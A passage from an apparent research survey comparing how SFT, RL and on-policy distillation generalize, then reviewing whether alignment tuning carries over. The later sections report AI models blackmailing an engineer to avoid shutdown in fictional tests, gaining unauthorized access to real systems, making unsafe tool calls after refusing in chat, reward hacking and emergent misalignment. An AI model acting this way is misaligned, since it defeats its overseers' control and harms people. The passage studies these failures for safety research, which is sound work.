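|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
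| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0. Both methods carried over to other kinds of reasoning, but their results differed on the tests in the last row. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, the base model scored 69.2, the RL model 70.0 and the SFT model 42.3.

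Some of SFT's losses probably come from the form of its answers. The SFT model scored 1.7 percent on questions about a conversation and 2.3 percent on a test of spotting invented facts, scores low enough to suggest that it often failed to answer in the form the grader expected. When asked to write a resignation email, it also filled its response with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a math problem. In that response, 158 tokens differed in rank from the base model's preferences, compared with 14 for the RL model.

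Other studies find that RL's advantage outside math is largely that models lose less of their existing ability. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models trained only on math by RL kept a more even set of other skills than models trained by SFT, but their gains outside math were limited. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models trained by SFT and then RL on a mathematical task improved on other standard tests, which the paper attributes to the RL stage. On one of those tests, however, part of the gain came from learning the required answer template during SFT. The base model had scored only 13 percent, largely because it ignored the template.

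### Whether the cause is on-policy data

Unlike ordinary SFT, RL uses rewards and on-policy data. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* identifies on-policy training as the key to transfer, whether the method is RL or supervised learning.

This fits the earlier finding in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training limits forgetting because it moves the model less. Huan and colleagues measured that movement as KL divergence from the base model. It was 0.372 on math problems and 0.283 on IFEval for an SFT model trained on solutions without long reasoning, compared with 0.084 and 0.019 for the RL model. SFT on math had therefore changed the model's behavior a lot even on requests unrelated to math.

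*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) separates the effect of fresh data from that of rewards more directly. The experiment tried to shorten a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning without reducing its accuracy. In both versions, the model was trained by SFT on its own responses, after a filter had removed wrong and overlong ones. When the model sampled new responses at every step, its reasoning became much shorter and its accuracy held. When it generated them in large batches, each covering 50 steps' worth of questions, its reasoning became only slightly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially. A model's own text can thus become outdated as training changes the model. The experiment shows that fresh data improve training, but it used math problems, so it doesn't show whether they help in a new domain.

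*Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) reports that SFT caused less forgetting of general reasoning when the training data matched the model's own output distribution.

### Varying the SFT prompts

If SFT failed in the card game because of its data, better data should fix it. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models trained with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed them, for example as the numbers 1 to 4.

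After ordinary SFT, two models solved more than 90 percent of familiar Sokoban puzzles but none of those with renamed moves. Lin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instructions, which had been identical in every training example. To check, they built a version in which the prompt gave the new names but the program accepted only the old ones. The models scored 93 and 90 percent on it, which showed that they could still solve the puzzles but kept using the move names from their training data.

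The researchers then tried two changes to the data: varying the instructions, such as by naming the moves with random words in each example, and adding worked reasoning before the answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban: familiar | Sokoban: moves renamed as random symbols | Cards: familiar | Cards: 11, 12 and 13 | Cards: five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 61% | 6% | 0% |
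| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 78% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 22% | 95% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 90% | 55% | 93% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts fixed the failure on renamed moves but did almost nothing for the original card experiment's rule, which counts face cards as 11, 12 or 13. When face cards counted as 5 or 7, varied prompts raised accuracy from about 24 to 70 percent. The original rule also requires unfamiliar arithmetic, and for that the model needed worked reasoning. Chu and colleagues' SFT result therefore reflects both the frozen prompt and the lack of worked reasoning in the training data.

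This comparison also has weaknesses. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained by RL on the same tasks, sampling 16 responses to each problem and keeping the correct ones. On familiar Sokoban puzzles, Llama reached only 43 percent with RL, compared with 99 percent with the best SFT data, so its poor RL results on new puzzles may be weak evidence of how RL generalizes. The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average over tests that included the shifted ones. Ordinary SFT typically did best on renamed instructions early in training and then collapsed, and a developer without those tests would not know when to stop.

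Stopping early is not always right either. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced the weak transfer of math SFT to other subjects with a short training schedule, but not with longer training.

### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, object that earlier comparisons gave RL far more data. In a typical RL run, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, while SFT usually gets only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 math problems and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside math, including science, planning, medicine and Chinese-language exams. RL raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

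For SFT, they varied the number of solutions and their source, which was either the stronger Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself.

| Source of the SFT solutions | One correct solution per problem (about 15,000) | As many samples as RL (about 138,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

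SFT on one solution per problem scored well below RL, whichever source the solutions came from. The best mixture, with 30 percent of its data from Qwen3-14B, reached only 40.1. SFT matched RL when trained on 138,000 samples from the RL-trained model.

The 90/10 mixture's lead over RL is too small to count as a win. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference has a standard error of about 0.6, the same size as the lead. The researchers also trained each model only once and picked the best mixture using the same tests they report. The results with Qwen3-8B-Base support a tie as well, with RL scoring 42.5 and the best mixture, now half and half, scoring 42.6.

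Hou and colleagues also checked whether SFT improved only because it trained for longer. They trained three times on the roughly 40,000 correct solutions, which takes nearly as much compute as one pass through the full set. The result was worse than with the full set, so the number of different solutions mattered more than the amount of training.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers some independent support. When each math problem had one reference solution, RL beat SFT on a single attempt. When problems had an average of 23 solutions each, SFT alone beat RL if the models had 8 or 32 attempts, although SFT followed by RL was still best on a single attempt.

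### Rare methods, or a better answer format?

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more samples to rare solution methods. Most solutions to a problem use a few common techniques, and techniques such as a parity argument or a bijection seldom appear. For example, a method used in 0.2 percent of solutions would appear about 30 times in a set of 15,000 and about 276 times in a set of 138,000. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so only the larger set would cover this one.

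To test the idea, the researchers had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, and it found 138 in all. Models trained on more solutions used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. The researchers then trained a model without the solutions that used rare methods. It used those methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro, 40 of them in a correct response. A model trained on unfiltered solutions used them 550 times, 108 of them in a correct response.

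This shows that the training data affect which methods a model tries. The researchers do not report how much the average score fell without the rare methods, so it is unclear whether those methods caused most of the rise.

They also prove a version of their account for a very small transformer. In the proof, RL learns all the correct methods equally and succeeds on shifted problems, while SFT succeeds only on methods that are common enough in its data. But the proof is for RL that starts from a model with no preference among methods. Real models start with strong preferences, which RL can strengthen, as the studies of lost variety found.

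Much of the apparent generalization in this experiment may be an ability to reason step by step and then give an answer the grader can read. The base model scored 9.2 percent on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and random guessing would score about 10 percent. RL raised this to 45.7 percent, and math practice is unlikely to have taught the model that much about law or biology. Three of the 12 benchmarks account for about four-fifths of RL's total gain. On five others, including a test of medical knowledge, the score changed by a point or less.

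That explanation also fits the effect of wrong answers in the data. About 71 percent of the 138,000 samples end in a wrong answer, yet adding them to the correct ones improved SFT. Hou and colleagues suggest that such solutions still contain correct steps. The model may also learn from them a style of working and an answer format that carry over to other tests.

### What SFT owes to RL

The rebuttals show that the SFT loss does not by itself prevent generalization, since a model can learn to handle new rules and subjects by copying suitable text. But developers may still need RL, because in both studies the best data came largely or entirely from models the researchers had trained with RL. When Hou and colleagues used only Qwen3-14B's solutions, SFT stayed 7 points behind RL even with 138,000 samples.

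The result also supports the on-policy account more than the paper's title suggests. The RL-trained model was a weaker teacher than Qwen3-14B but gave better results. It started from the same Qwen2.5-7B model as the student, so its solutions were closer to what the student would have produced than Qwen3-14B's were.

RL takes less total compute than SFT in this experiment. By the counting rule used earlier, RL without a KL penalty takes about 8 operations per parameter for each token. To reproduce the result with SFT, a developer has to run RL first, then sample new solutions and train on them, which takes about 8 more. If the solutions are of similar length, SFT takes roughly twice the compute to reach the same score. SFT makes more sense when someone else has already trained and released a suitable model, or when one set of solutions can be used to train several models.

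Most developers run SFT before RL, so they seldom have to choose between them, and the variety of the SFT data still matters after RL. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on examples from one to five teacher models, keeping the total number of examples the same, and then trained it with RL on math. With up to eight attempts at a problem, models trained on several teachers' examples always scored higher than those trained on one teacher's. With 64 attempts, they scored higher in 27 comparisons and lower in four.

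*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) instead leaves the SFT loss unchanged and uses sampling to turn solutions from outside sources into text closer to what the model would generate. If such methods work broadly, developers could get some of the benefit of on-policy data without running RL first.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model generates a response and a stronger teacher model supplies target probabilities for each token of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares it with the two older methods as follows.

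| Method | Who writes the training text | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Someone else | On every token |
| RL | The model itself | One score per response |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | On every token |

A common form of the loss adds up the divergence between student S and teacher T at each position t of the student's response y:

L = average over the student's responses of Σ KL(S(· | x, y before t) ‖ T(· | x, y before t))

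Suppose the student has written "3 × 4 =" and gives "12" and "7" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence at that position is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01) = 1.61

Training moves probability from "7" to "12" at the point where the student was likely to go wrong. RL would show the student only that the whole response had failed. SFT would train it on the teacher's solutions, which might never include the situations its own mistakes lead to. Thinking Machines Lab traces the idea to DAGGER, a 2010 method in which a teacher evaluates the situations the learner reaches.

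McKay reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that a model reached 70 percent on the AIME 2024 math competition with 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation, compared with 17,920 for RL. This is a tenfold saving, although the headline gives thirtyfold. The GPU-hour figures may come from the Qwen3 team, whose recipe Thinking Machines reproduced. Neither figure appears to include the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation saves compute mainly for developers who already have a strong teacher, as the makers of Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra did.

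There is less evidence about domain shift. The finding that on-policy supervised training carries over from math to other tasks is encouraging, but a competition score doesn't measure performance in law or medicine.

Training on the student's own text can also fail. In self-distillation, the same model serves as teacher and student, but the teacher is given extra information, such as the solution to the problem. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tried this on five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length. Accuracy on math competitions fell by as much as a relative 17 percent, which would take a model from 60 to about 50 percent. The student's text was on-policy throughout, so the drop must have come from the teacher's feedback, possibly because feedback based on a known solution is a poor guide to finding one.

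## Does the conduct taught by alignment tuning carry over to new settings?

Conduct learned in alignment tuning, such as honesty, refusing harmful requests and respecting limits, carries over only partly to new settings. Models that refuse a harmful request in chat often carry it out when given software tools. Yet tuning on one narrow kind of bad advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Recent experiments suggest that good conduct spreads further when the training data explain the reasons for it, but later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken that conduct.

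### What reward models learned to favor

In an early study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) asked whether reward models learn to recognize responses that follow instructions or only responses that appear to. They made 69 pairs of datasets, then trained a reward model on the first dataset in each pair and tested it on the second. The model had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would be right half the time.

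In most pairs, the two datasets covered very different material, such as Python programming and US history, or easy and hard puzzles. Other pairs tested for a particular mistake. For example, the researchers trained a model on ordinary instructions and tested it on prompts that mention a $100 reward for disobeying.

Low accuracy on the second dataset could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, not that the training failed to carry over. To separate the two, the researchers calculated

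elicitation = accuracy after training on the first dataset / accuracy after training on the second

A LLaMA-30B reward model trained on Python problems chose correctly on 84 percent of history questions, an elicitation of 87 percent. It did much worse on response pairs designed to expose mistakes. It often preferred a plainly disobedient response when the prompt mentioned $100, and it favored an accurate answer even when the instruction was to give a wrong one.

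The model had apparently learned to favor something that usually goes along with following instructions. Across all the tests, it was right 66 percent of the time, but 70 percent of the time it chose the response that was more probable under the untuned language model. Larger models did better on distant subjects but no better on the tests for particular mistakes, so a developer who checked only distant subjects would have been too optimistic.

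Clymer and colleagues also tried methods that read a judgment from the model's internal features. The best of these beat LoRA on 15 difficult pairs, though the researchers had chosen those pairs partly because standard fine-tuning did badly on them. It still performed close to chance or worse on six of the 15.

### Refusing in chat but acting with tools

A reward model only scores responses, whereas an assistant with tools can send money or change a record. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested refusals on a new category of harm, but the model only had to write text. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over from text to actions in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with a chat version and versions for a model that had tools, such as a tool for changing a student's grade. A program checked each tool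 call for forbidden actions, such as skipping a required approval.

The table shows how often each model refused in chat, and how often it made an unsafe tool call for a request it had refused in chat. The last two columns compare neutral background instructions with ones that include a safety reminder.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after chat refusal | Neutral instructions | Safety reminder |
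|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often as Llama. Command R used a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figure doesn't show good judgment. The safety reminder helped every model, but it helped Mistral only slightly. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so some of the difference may come from the wording and not from access to the tools.

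A model can refuse a request in writing and still act on it in the same response. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool for fetching web pages and asked them to use a given page for a harmful purpose. The models also wrote a refusal alongside 33.6 percent of the calls they made. The researchers then trained models to refuse in plain text only. In three cases, the model made harmful tool calls less often afterward and could still use the tool for harmless requests. Some of the training therefore carried over to tool use, but harmful calls did not stop.

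Counting only tool calls can also understate how often a model responds harmfully. Mistral-7B fetched the page for 7.8 percent of the harmful requests, but 67.2 percent of its responses were harmful because it usually answered using information learned in training.

### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude 4, a 2025 generation of its assistant. In fictional tests where the model worked on its own towards a goal and learned that someone planned to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was a lack of relevant safety training, since nearly all of the model's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining data, which includes many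 stories about dangerous AI.

Two findings support this explanation. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good conduct depended partly on that name. Further reinforcement learning for harmlessness reduced the misconduct, which makes it less likely that the existing safety training was rewarding such behavior.

The researchers then added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the chat training. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools did not help answer them. Conduct in the fictional tests improved faster than with chat training alone. The paper calls this improvement substantial in its introduction and "small but significant" in its detailed results.

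Anthropic had reported a related result in November 2025, in a study of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly). Misconduct persisted in autonomous tasks after chat-style safety training.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Bad conduct can also spread well beyond the tasks in the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it deceptive or hostile in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

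*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduces the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned responses rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and the model's honesty score fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal features in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. This raised the honesty score to between 74 and 80 percent, well above its original level, but did not fully repair the model's other conduct, since more than 20 percent of responses were still misaligned.

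Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the same narrow tuning also leads to much worse responses to some questions than to others. They could partly predict which questions would be most affected by using the model's internal features before that tuning, so the pattern depends on the starting model as well as on the new data.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a simple picture of how training in one setting can change conduct in another. Suppose a model's responses are a mixture of two patterns of behavior:

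π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x)

Training may change the weights w₁ and w₂ without changing the patterns. In that case, whichever pattern receives more reward in training becomes dominant in every setting, including those where it produces bad behavior.

Researchers taught a small Gemma model two patterns of behavior, called Alice and Bob. Under Alice, the model answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B. Under Bob, it does the opposite. At first the model followed each pattern about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40 to 63 percent, but accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40 percent to zero. The model still had the knowledge to answer them, but training had led it to follow the Alice pattern and refuse.

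The researchers built both patterns into the model, so the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible. But if ordinary training works partly in this way, the similarity of two settings is a poor guide to whether conduct will carry over. That depends more on how the selected pattern behaves in the second setting.

### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the most direct remedy for the blackmail problem by training Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas like those in the tests. They measured misconduct as an average over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

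| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, the model avoided the harmful action in every example, but training on these examples helped little. For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the training responses, then removed the instructions before training. The new responses discussed the ethics of the situation more explicitly, and training on them worked much better.

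The advice data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, though they contained only about one twenty-eighth as much text. In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the data are much less like the tests, in which the model itself must act. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct on such audits, so a low score on the blackmail test would have been falsely reassuring.

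The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, misconduct was 19 percent, barely below the starting point. Rewriting can improve a response in several ways, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of better advice.

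The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Such documents may work by changing what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an assistant should behave, then gave them all the same alignment tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on which documents they had been trained on. A set of good examples can fit several principles, and the documents seem to influence which principle the model learns.

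Training against a test can improve a model's conduct beyond that test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, by trying to improve scores on public safety tests. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each agent worked on several tests at once, which may have made it harder to succeed with a fix that worked on only one.

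### Results outside the tests

Anthropic has used the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which showed no misconduct on the blackmail and related tests. But Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

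The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that the conduct taught by some training data carries over to tests that differ greatly from that data, but they found that data by trying many versions, most of which worked less well. They also tested only a limited set of situations and caution that their tests can't rule out harmful autonomous actions in others.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the test setup had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic blames its own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Refusing to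 blackmail someone in a staged dilemma is different from noticing during an assigned hacking exercise that the target is real, so success on the first gives limited evidence about the second.

### How harmless tuning weakens refusals

Good conduct can also weaken when a developer fine-tunes a finished assistant for another purpose. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on only harmless data, producing 138 versions (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled rose by at least 10 percentage points.

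The type of data made a large difference. General instruction data weakened refusals in most cases. One such dataset, Alpaca, did so in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, raising the rate by a median of 22 points. School math problems and medical exam questions usually changed the rate by only a few points. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to tune an assistant on discharge notes, but math problems raised OLMo-2-13B's rate by 23 to 35 points.

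The tuned models could have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or kept it but stopped acting on it. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of request using the original model's internal features, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. Using features from the end of the user's request, the classifier was still at least 97.7 percent accurate on every version, including one that fulfilled 91.7 percent of harmful requests.

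The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the model began its answer, where the features of harmful requests had moved toward those of harmless ones. In the versions with weaker refusals, the classifier typically missed 39 percent of harmful requests at this point. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that tuning on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that turns a model's recognition of harm into a refusal. If so, a repair may not need to teach the model again to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. However, a classifier can only show that the information is present, which doesn't establish that the model uses it.

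Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on math data makes a model less safe. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after math tuning, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after tuning on the same dataset. Both studies used LoRA, so the tuning method doesn't explain the disagreement. Developers therefore can't assume that math data will leave refusals intact.

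### Whether the training objective matters

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, asked whether some ways of tuning on harmless tasks do less damage. They compared SFT, DPO and ORPO with three variations on SFT. One adds a KL penalty. Another, conditional tuning, puts a label such as "safe" before each prompt. The third, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for bad behavior to half the training prompts, so that the model associates the behavior with being asked for it.

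The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled when the requests were worded to get around its refusals. Each figure is an average over several amounts of training.

| Method | School math | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Conditional tuning | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
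| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| DPO | 9.1 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 11.6 |
| ORPO | 6.8 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 11.5 |

The paper's abstract reports that the methods diverge sharply with more training, and that ORPO and the KL penalty substantially reduce the damage. These averages give little support for that. In the last three columns, the differences are smaller than the margins of error, which are nearly 2 points. ORPO did best on math, but the KL penalty did worst there.

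After the longest training run, 800,000 tokens of math, ORPO's rate was 8.7 percent and inoculation prompting's was 9.3 percent, so averaging in the shorter runs did not hide a large difference between them. ORPO solved fewer of the math problems, 60.0 percent compared with 73.5 percent for inoculation prompting.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective either. DPO and ORPO used preference pairs in which some rejected responses were unsafe, so they received safety information that plain SFT did not. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the paper's formula subtracts it from the loss, which would reward moving away from the original model. The subtraction may be a misprint, but it is a reason not to draw conclusions about KL penalties from this result.

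Vennemeyer and colleagues found a clearer difference on questionnaires about narcissistic, manipulative and psychopathic traits. After the longest training runs on math, models tuned with SFT, DPO or inoculation prompting agreed with statements expressing these traits more often than the original model did. Models tuned with ORPO or the KL penalty showed no significant change. The drift was limited, since scores on tests of truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable. Agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire also doesn't show that a model would act on it.

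Whether a tuned model refuses harmful requests also depends partly on chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a tuning run with the same model and data but a different random seed, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled typically varied by 5 percentage points, and in one case by 26. A developer therefore has to test each tuned model's refusals before release, even if an earlier model from the same recipe passed.
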